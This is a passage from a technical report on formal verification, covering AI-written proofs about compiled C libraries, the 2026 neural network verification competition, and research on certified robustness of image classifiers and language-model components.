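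The compiled program also contains much more code than the library under test. It is statically linked, so it includes its own copy of the standard C library routines it uses, such as those that allocate memory. The proof has to deal with these routines too, but the 391 lines do not include them. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions. The xv6 kernel compiles to about 1.3 instructions per line, and at that rate 391 lines of C would produce only about 500 instructions. If the cJSON binary has anywhere near 18,000 instructions, most of its proof must concern code outside those 391 lines.

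OpenNET's figures work out at 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. The xv6 proof, which also starts from machine code but establishes a stronger property, has about 83. The weaker property needs less proof per instruction, as one would expect, so the ratio of 1,600 is a poor measure of how hard it is to rule out crashes.

AI also removes much of the reason to keep proofs short. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once a theorem is stated correctly, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. Langley makes two exceptions. People who maintain a proof by hand need to be able to adapt it when the code changes, and a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. Adaptability matters less if an AI can redo the proof after each change, but the memory limit remains.

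The advantages of proving properties of machine code may justify the extra length. Leip notes that the method removes the compiler from the trusted base and works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code. It also let Anthropic verify existing libraries without first rewriting them in a language designed for proofs.

### What the theorems leave out

A theorem about a fuzz test covers the library only as that test uses it. The simplified cJSON test reads JSON but never writes it, so a proof for this test would not cover the functions that write JSON. An application may also call the same functions in a different order or with different settings. The 123 libraries therefore have verified entry points but may still contain bugs, including the kinds that the theorems rule out for the tests.

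The theorems also assume a simplified setting, in which each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They therefore don't cover errors that arise only when threads share data, or faults in the real hardware or operating system. Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, not the version people had already installed.

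Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries in a different setting. Their computers have x86 or Arm processors, and their programs load a shared copy of glibc, the usual standard C library on Linux, at startup. The project used musl, a simpler alternative. Leip compares the two versions of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised for speed. A typical C program with glibc on x86 also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own code.

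Leip and colleagues started work on x86 programs with glibc in mid-September 2026 and published a first proof six weeks later. The proof covers every run of one statically linked program and shows that any run reaching the program's main function ends in a specified way. However, the theorem does not rule out that the program crashes or gets stuck while glibc starts up, and it assumes one specific processor. Moving from RISC-V to ordinary computers is therefore feasible, but the evidence so far is much weaker than for the 123 libraries.

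The 239 figure also counts only successes. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the targets whose code needed no changes, as well as specifications for the targets that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work. The failures could show whether the method has trouble mainly with larger programs or with particular kinds of code.

### Stronger theorems about compiled code

The same project also proved some stronger properties. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. A function that merely copied its input would satisfy the round-trip theorem for zlib but not this standard, which requires a header and a checksum.

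Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a Verus proof that it follows a specification of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. CPython has no formal definition, so no one can prove that the specification matches it. The researchers instead compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

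Google DeepMind chose a single library and much stronger properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. One property is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

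The Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean, more than four times the average for Anthropic's 123 libraries, though the comparison is rough because lines of Lean and Rocq are not equivalent. A clearer difference is that Anthropic could take its specifications from existing fuzz tests, whereas the Signal proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

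## How large are the networks that verification tools handle in competition?

The largest network with a stated size in the 2026 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) has 138 million parameters, and the winning verifier proved every property in that network's benchmark. The same verifier left more than a third of the instances unsettled for two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Difficulty depends heavily on how many inputs can vary and which operations the network performs, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of what a verifier can do.

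### How the competition works

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Researchers, many of them developers of competing tools, propose the benchmarks, each a set of related instances. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. That is about one instance for every ten C tasks in the software competition. Thirteen tools took part, whereas *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven.

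Teams choose among three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on one whose graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. Each of the 1,080 instances with small sentence classifiers has a limit of 20 seconds, while the limits for the 18 instances with the largest network average 20 minutes.

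A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for returning no answer, but it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, however many instances the benchmark has. Unlike the organisers of the software competition, they usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that works.

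α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It had also won in 2024 and 2025. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2024 competition. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

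One entrant, SuperSimple, served as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes linear bounds without splitting any neurons. It solved 1,551 instances, but only 544 of those answers were proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, produced about four times as many proofs, so most of its proofs needed more than basic bounds.

### Parameters and varying inputs

For most benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues list both the number of parameters and the effective input dimension, which is the number of input values that can vary. The two can differ enormously. One benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: a distance and four numbers that determine the rest of the scene. The generator draws a vehicle at the requested distance, and a second part of the network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The property to be verified is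 that the estimate stays close to the requested distance.

The table gives the results of the most successful tool on eleven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
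| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 (ACT reported 200) | 0 | 62% (ACT: 100%) |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89% |
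| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A benchmark can have a high share of solved instances but few or no proofs, because counterexamples also count as solutions and each requires only one bad input. All 36 answers for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples. So were all six answers for a Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million varying inputs, far more than VGGNet-16 has.

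The shares also depend on how the proposers selected the instances. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks test ResNets, which are image classifiers with connections that skip layers, on small labelled images. The proposers removed images that a basic method could already verify, so the 20 percent that remained unsolved for CIFAR-100 is a share of the harder images. Verifiers would do better on a random sample.

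### VGGNet-16

VGGNet-16 classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. The benchmark's properties concern whether changes to the picture can make the network misclassify it. They range from the easiest, where only one pixel can change, to the hardest, where all 150,528 values can change at once.

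Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is z for the original picture and each varying input can change by at most ε. The sum stays between z − εW and z + εW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the varying inputs. If this interval does not contain zero, the neuron is stable and the verifier never has to split it. The interval is narrower when ε is smaller or fewer inputs vary.

The effect is very large when only one pixel can change. The first layer of VGGNet-16 has about 3.2 million neurons, 64 for each position in the picture. Each neuron takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, so a single pixel affects at most nine positions, or 576 neurons. The rest keep their values from the original picture. The affected area grows in later layers, but verification starts with very little uncertainty. When every pixel can change, the verifier has to find bounds for all 3.2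 million neurons in the first layer alone.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which came third and fourth overall, proved 15 each. Five more tools listed the benchmark among those they entered but solved none of it.

The running times suggest that the instances fall into two groups. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 17 seconds on most of them and 26 seconds on one, but between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on each of the last three. Vibecheck took about 35 seconds on each of the first fifteen and 1,059 seconds on its sixteenth. The similar times on the fast instances suggest that the tools spent most of their time on fixed work, such as loading the network and computing bounds once, and did little searching. The three slow instances probably have many more varying pixels or a larger ε.

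Ladner and colleagues do not state ε or the number of varying pixels in each instance. The result therefore shows that a verifier can prove something about a network of this size, but it does not show how large a change to a photograph the network can withstand.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) had already reported robustness results for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, and the slightly larger VGG19 two years before the competition adopted VGG16. It used small input sets built from an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a classification. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes properties with up to about 95,000 varying inputs. The organisers left out changes to the whole picture because the program that read the specification files could not handle them. *The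 Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists VGG16 again, and in 2026 it was still the largest network with a stated size.

The increase from 95,000 inputs to all 150,528 is thus partly due to better file handling, as well as better verifiers. The ACAS Xu networks, which have only 13,000 parameters and have not changed since 2017, provide clearer evidence of progress. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs.

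### Why the competition's transformers are so small

A vision transformer applies the transformer architecture, which underlies large language models, to images. It cuts each picture into square patches and compares the patches with one another. The two vision transformers in the competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, so VGGNet-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger one.

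The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made the models shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. One has two layers and the other three. They sort the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, with accuracies of 59.78 and 62.21 percent. The property to verify is local robustness with ε = 1/255, which lets each colour value change by up to one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

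The difficulty comes from attention, the operation that compares the patches. For each patch i, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. It then combines them as follows:

```
score:   s_ij = q_i · k_j
weight:  a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + ... + exp(s_in))
output:  o_i  = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + ... + a_in v_n
```

In a ReLU network, each weighted sum multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, so the sum is a linear function of those inputs. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input image, so computing the score involves multiplying uncertain numbers by each other. Computing the output also involves multiplying uncertain numbers, in this case the attention weights and the values.

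Linear bounds fit such products badly. If x and y each range from 0 to 2, the tightest linear bounds on xy are 0 and 2x + 2y − 4 from below, and 2x and 2y from above. At x = y = 1, these bounds allow any value from 0 to 2, although the product is exactly 1. Splitting the range of x in half reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. Further splits reduce the error but never eliminate it, whereas a single split makes linear bounds on a ReLU exact.

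The second line of the calculation, softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It causes another problem because each score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, but interval arithmetic gives 0.07 to 3.69 because it treats the numerator and denominator as independent. Verifiers use tighter bounds, but they still have to approximate a curved function of many variables.

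These errors accumulate because every patch interacts with every other. The three-layer model cuts a 32 by 32 picture into 16 patches, which makes 256 pairs. In each layer, each of the three attention heads computes a score for every pair.

The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the current input, which would give the verifier another nonlinear function to bound. Batch normalisation uses constants from training, so it is linear when the finished network runs.

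Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each. Vibecheck proved 111 and PyRAT proved 70. Brix and colleagues describe an extension of α,β-CROWN's branch and bound that can split general nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs.

ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 in under 1.5 seconds each. The benchmark is a poor test of whether the proofs are correct, because its proposers removed the pictures for which they found counterexamples. Caution is reasonable, since *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) used hidden counterexamples to expose bugs in leading verifiers, and a 2024 version of the verifier Marabou turned out to be unsound on these same transformers.

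### Why size alone does not predict difficulty

A verifier's running time is roughly the time for one bound computation multiplied by the number of cases it has to examine. A larger network makes each computation slower, but the number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds are.

The first factor grew little between the smallest and largest image classifiers in the table. α,β-CROWN's quickest proofs took about 1.4 seconds for the transformers and 9 seconds for VGGNet-16, which has some 1,800 times as many parameters. The verifier ran out of time on the harder transformer instances.

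The drone benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, is difficult even though its network is tiny. The network combines a controller with a simplified model of the drone's motion and has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. The verifier has to show that the controller keeps the drone stable, using a function that measures how far the drone is from its target state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but no other tool proved any. By contrast, SuperSimple proved 120 instances for malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, without splitting any neurons. The drone benchmark is probably harder because its property covers a wide range of states, in which many neurons can switch on or off.

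In principle, a small network can be as hard to analyse as a logic puzzle. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical formulas into networks with between 100 and 35,000 parameters. Each input represents a variable that is true (1) or false (0). One output indicates whether the formula holds, and the other detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The verifier must either find a permitted input that makes the formula true or prove that none exists. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a solution for each of the 50 instances that had one, but could not prove that any of the other 50 had none.

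The same function can also be easier or harder to verify depending on how a network computes it. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites the network in an instance so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. In a benchmark of these rewritten networks and some of the originals, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT solved 90 percent, and Bright, a newer verifier, solved 68 percent.

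Training also affects how hard a network is to verify, because it determines the weights and therefore how many neurons are unstable. The networks in the CORA benchmark all have seven layers of 250 neurons but were trained in three ways, two of which aim to make verification easier. With a limit of 30 seconds, the best tools left 28 of the benchmark's 180 instances unsolved. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are also easier to verify because their developers used a verifier's bounds in training. A network of the same size trained only for accuracy could be much harder to verify.

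## How large are the networks with guarantees in research papers?

Research papers report strict guarantees for networks with up to two billion parameters, about fifteen times as many as VGGNet-16, the largest network for which Ladner and colleagues give a parameter count. However, the two-billion-parameter network has a structure chosen to make the proof easy. For ordinary transformers, strict proofs about a whole network have covered only networks with a few million parameters, and results for larger language models concern single layers or rely partly on sampling. Randomized smoothing works for a model of any size, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a modified version of the model.

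### A network designed for its proof

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes an image classifier whose output cannot change by more than its input does. Changes are measured by ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, so LipNeXt is 1-Lipschitz.

Once K is known, proving local robustness takes one run of the network and one division, and the verifier doesn't have to split any unstable neurons. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score. If the score for a picture is 0.8 and K is 1, the picture has to change by at least 0.8 before the score can reach zero, so any smaller change leaves the answer the same.

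For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of K. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid value, but it can be far too large. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has K = 2 and the product is 4. Together, though, the two layers return their input unchanged, so their combined K is 1. Over dozens of layers, the product can become so large that the proof covers almost no change to the input.

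LipNeXt avoids this because its main layers preserve distances exactly. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. The activation function takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can bring two inputs closer together but never move them farther apart.

The network also has to combine information from different parts of the picture. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, and convolutions, the usual alternative, generally stretch some inputs. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and does the rest with the orthogonal matrices.

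The largest version has 32 blocks, each with two orthogonal matrices of 5,792 by 5,792 numbers, for a total of about 2.1 billion parameters. Only about half of them can vary independently, because the entries of an orthogonal matrix constrain one another.

Hu and colleagues trained separate versions on ImageNet for two values of ε. The version for ε = 36/255 classifies 57.0 percent of the test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent. For ε = 1, the figures are 41.0 and 22.4 percent. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 1 allows a single colour value to change from one extreme to the other. If the change is spread evenly across the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture, each value can move by only two thirds of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

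The extra parameters have brought modest gains. Doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 by 1.3 percentage points. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has 86 million parameters and reaches 40.7 percent at ε = 36/255, half a percentage point less than LipNeXt, though it was also trained on additional generated images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images, an older network with 1.1 billion parameters does worse than a LipNeXt with 64 million.

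These values of ε are not comparable with those in the competition, where every input value may change by ε at once. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 55/255, which a proof for 36/255 does not cover. The choice of distance matters a lot for BRONet's results on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 57.2 percent at an ℓ2 distance of 72/255, but only 21.0 percent of its answers stayed correct when attackers could change every value by 8/255. Networks trained for that kind of change have a certified accuracy of about 35 percent against it.

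### Whole transformers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers called an embedding for each one. Verifiers usually start after this step and let each number in the embeddings vary by up to ε.

*NLP Verification* (2024) reviews earlier methods for verifying text models, which used interval bounds, zonotopes or randomized smoothing. DeepT, for example, used zonotopes to show that replacing words with synonyms would not change a transformer's answer. A later zonotope method handled networks with up to ten transformer layers, but they had far fewer than a million parameters.

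Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a somewhat larger model, BERT-tiny, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model has two layers and 4.4 million parameters, and it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They ran α-CROWN, the bounding method that the competition's winner builds on, after replacing an activation function that the tool did not support. α-CROWN proved that the model's answer stays the same for eight of ten sentences at ε = 0.002. Ten sentences are too few to estimate a success rate, but the eight proofs show that such guarantees are possible for a model of this size.

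Even the figure of 4.4 million parameters overstates how much of the network is verified. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so two layers of width 128 have about 0.4 million. Most of the rest are in the embedding table, which the network uses before verification begins.

### Single layers of GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues' main results are about the attention heads in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads that compute attention separately. The researchers asked whether a head always gives the most weight to the same token when the embeddings vary.

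Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier only has to show that one score stays above all the others. The scores share a query, and tracking this makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose the query q is a single number between 1 and 3, and the keys of two tokens are 5 and 4. The scores 5q and 4q then range from 5 to 15 and from 4 to 12. These intervals overlap, so interval arithmetic cannot show which score is larger. But 5q minus 4q is q, which is always positive, so the first score is always larger. Zhang and colleagues' method, based on constrained polynomial zonotopes, keeps such products as formulas and can cancel the common parts.

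The table gives the share of cases in which each method certified the most-attended token in GPT-2 at ε = 0.001. The last column gives the share in which attacks failed to change that token, which is an upper limit on the share any sound method could certify.

| Layer | Zhang and colleagues' method | CROWN | Interval arithmetic | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (layer 0) | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
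| Second (layer 1) | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |

CROWN's 0.2 percent is partly due to a technical problem with how it handles softmax in a network this wide, so that figure is weak evidence about what linear bounds could achieve.

These results cover only a small part of the model. The scores in the first layer depend on 2 × 768², or about 1.2 million, query and key weights. For the second layer, the verifier also has to include the whole first layer, which brings the total to about 8.3 million. The changes are also small. An ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantees do not cover replacing even one word.

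Verifying the first layer can still reveal differences between heads that running the model on examples would miss. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in this layer that attend to the previous occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences at ε = 0.0005. They certified the most-attended token in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

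### Why bounds loosen with depth

The bounds on the first layer's outputs include values that no input produces. The bounds on the second layer's outputs have to allow for these values and add an error of their own, so the error grows from layer to layer. The multiplications in attention make it grow faster. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, so does their product, but if the bounds are twice as wide, the product can lie anywhere between −4 and 4.

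In a small two-layer transformer, Zhang and colleagues found that the bounds from an ordinary polynomial zonotope method widened from 0.10 at the input to 0.29 after the first layer and 6.64 after the second layer's attention step. Adding the condition that attention weights sum to 1 reduced the last figure to 2.92, which was not enough for deeper networks. In a four-layer model, a layer-by-layer analysis certified 12.5 percent of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth, although attacks failed in most of those cases.

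The researchers therefore replaced all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation, calculated from the network's derivatives at the original input. This stops errors from building up from layer to layer, but a proof needs an upper limit on the approximation's error. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives one strict limit. For the first three layers of the small model, the constants are 20.3, 9.4 and 11.6, and their product is about 2,200. The corresponding product for LipNeXt is 1, however many layers it has.

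The strict limit was between 75 and 2,000 times as large as an estimate from 30 sampled points, so Zhang and colleagues used the estimate multiplied by a safety factor. They describe all their results as sound, but a sampled estimate can miss the largest error. The 47.9 percent for the second layer is therefore not strictly proven, and it is not a statistical guarantee either, because nobody has calculated the probability that it is wrong. The 70.2 percent for the first layer does not have this problem, since there are no earlier layers to approximate.

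For the whole of GPT-2, the same method certified that the most likely next token stays the same for 92 percent of 50 inputs at ε = 0.001, and for 40 percent at ε = 0.002. With a safety factor of 1.5, attacks had refuted two of the certificates. After the researchers raised the factor to 2, their attacks found no more counterexamples. In the four-layer model, however, they report certifying 85 percent of cases in the last layer at ε = 0.005, while attacks failed in only 80 percent. If both figures refer to the same cases, some of those certificates must be wrong.

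Wider models bring further problems. For the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of cases at ε = 0.0005, while attacks failed in 90.9 percent. Each input took about 45 minutes.

### Stand-ins for the layers of larger models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives strict bounds connected with larger language models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. These bounds mostly concern sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers use to interpret a model. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the numbers passing through one layer of the model while only a few of the autoencoder's many neurons are active. People can then label those neurons and read them as a summary of what the model is processing.

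The summary is misleading if the autoencoder fails to reproduce the numbers. Ladner and Althoff therefore prove that, for every input in a given box, each number in the output differs from the corresponding input number by at most δ. They make the box just large enough to contain the values the language model produces for several paraphrases of a sentence.

This property compares the autoencoder's output with its input, so the proof doesn't involve the language model's weights. But the autoencoder for a single layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 inputs, 131,072 hidden neurons and 2,048 outputs, or about 537 million weights, nearly four times the number of parameters in VGGNet-16. The researchers ran all their experiments on a laptop, with a median time of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer.

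Such a large network is manageable because it has only one hidden layer. Approximation errors arise only at that layer, and no later nonlinear layer enlarges them. Together with the GPT-2 results, this suggests that depth is a greater obstacle to verification than the number of parameters.

The bounds are most useful for small changes. For layer 1 of Llama and paraphrases that replace one word, the median proved value of δ was 0.225, and the median error found through attacks was 0.055. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, these medians rose to 1.935 and 0.187. This autoencoder keeps only its 32 most active neurons. With the larger changes, for 131,037 of the 131,072 neurons, the verifier could not determine whether they would be among those 32.

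Some of the bounds for GPT-2 compare one of the language model's own feed-forward parts, which has about 4.7 million weights, to a network that imitates it. Ladner and Althoff hope to extend such results to a whole model by proving that every output of one layer lies inside the input box of the next, but they have not yet done so. For the sixth layer's autoencoder in GPT-2, the boxes would have to be about five times as large, and the verifier's bounds loosen quickly as the boxes grow.

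### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and obtaining it doesn't require analysing the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the standard version in 2019.

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each input value. Let p_A be the probability that the network returns class A for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most likely class. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every change to the input with an ℓ2 distance below

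```
R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
```

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that someone changes the input by a distance r. The noisy copies of the old and new inputs form two identical clouds whose centres are r apart. The proof uses nothing about the network except p_A and p_B, so it has to cover the network for which the change does the most damage. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, that network divides the inputs along flat boundaries at right angles to the change. Only the noise in the direction of the change then matters, and the calculation involves a single normal random number:

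```
probability of A after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)
probability of B after the change ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)
```

Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as the first bound is above the second. Since Φ is always increasing, this is true when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the formula.

For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05. The inverse values are 1.28 and −1.64, so R = 0.25 × 2.92 = 0.73. At that distance, both bounds are about 43 percent.

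The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows p_A exactly. If the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to class A, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives R = 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it assigns all of 100,000 copies to class A, R rises only to 1.9. Larger guarantees therefore soon require far more copies, even for a network that never makes a mistake on noisy inputs.

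The formula does not include the network's size, so doubling the number of parameters may double the running time but does not loosen the bound. The method works as well for attention as for ReLU. However, the model must recognise inputs with noise added, or p_A will be too low to prove anything.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues addressed this by removing the noise before classification. They placed a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, with 552 million parameters in front of an existing classifier with 305 million, and certified 71 percent of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 41.2 percent at the much smaller distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. However, Carlini and colleagues' method gives a weaker kind of guarantee than LipNeXt's and requires many runs of both models for every picture.

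The theorem does not guarantee the original network's answer on any single input. That network could return the wrong class in a tiny region right next to a picture, and noisy copies of the picture would almost never fall into it. The noisy copies are also much farther from the picture than the inputs that the guarantee covers. For a picture with 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is about 194 away, while R in the example is 0.73. Anyone who wants the guarantee in practice therefore has to use the smoothed classifier, with all its extra runs.

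Words are not numbers, so text requires a different kind of noise. One option is to hide most of the words at random. Suppose a language model classifies a 100-word request as harmful or harmless, but is given only 10 randomly chosen words each time. If an attacker replaces three words, at least one of them is visible in 27 percent of the samples, so the probability of each answer can change by at most 27 percentage points. If the model originally answered "harmful" in 80 percent of samples, it still does so in at least 53 percent, which remains a majority. With four replaced words, this argument no longer guarantees a majority.

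The calculation is the same for a language model of any size. But an attacker who can replace 30 words affects 98 percent of the samples, which leaves no useful guarantee. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, because it certifies the most common one. A model writing an essay might never produce the same text twice, so no answer would be the most common.

The table compares the main results. For partial guarantees, it lists the size of the whole model separately from the number of parameters the calculation involves.

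| Network | Parameters | Kind of guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2.1 billion | Deterministic, whole network | 22.4% certified accuracy at ℓ2 distance 1 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Deterministic, whole network | All 18 competition instances proved |
| BERT-tiny, modified | 4.4 million, about 0.4 million after the embeddings | Deterministic, all layers after the embeddings | 8 of 10 sentences at ε = 0.002 |
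| GPT-2, first-layer attention | 124 million, about 1.2 million involved | Deterministic, part of the network | 70.2% of cases at ε = 0.001 |
| Autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.2 1B | 537 million, none from Llama itself | Deterministic, whole autoencoder | Median error bound of 0.225 for one-word changes |
| GPT-2, second-layer attention | 124 million, about 8.3 million involved | Sampled estimate, no stated error probability | 47.9% of cases at ε = 0.001 |
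| GPT-2, next token | 124 million | Sampled estimate, no stated error probability | 92% of inputs at ε = 0.001 |
| Diffusion denoiser with classifier, 2022 | 857 million | Statistical, smoothed classifier only | 71% certified accuracy at ℓ2 distance 0.5 |

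## Which measure of size allows a comparison of networks with programs?

No single measure of size ranks verified networks and verified programs fairly. VGGNet-16 takes up more than 10,000 times as many bytes as the seL4 kernel, but seL4 has far more lines of code. Most measures apply only to networks or only to programs, and the few that apply to both poorly predict how hard a proof is. Several figures, given together with the property proved, are more informative.

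### Lines of code and machine instructions

Lines of code measure how much text programmers wrote, which is also roughly how much text a proof about the source code has to cover. They are useless for networks. This function, with a few dozen more lines for its helper functions, runs VGGNet-16:

```python
def vgg16(x, layers):
    for repeats in [2, 2, 3, 3, 3]:
        for _ in range(repeats):
            x = relu(convolve(x, next(layers)))
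        x = max_pool(x)
    x = relu(multiply(flatten(x), next(layers)))
    x = relu(multiply(x, next(layers)))
    return multiply(x, next(layers))
```

Everything the network learned is in `layers`, which holds 138 million numbers of four bytes each, or about 550 megabytes. The same code would run with random numbers in their place. A programmer could replace the loops with a separate assignment for each neuron, and the program would compute the same function in more than 13 million lines.

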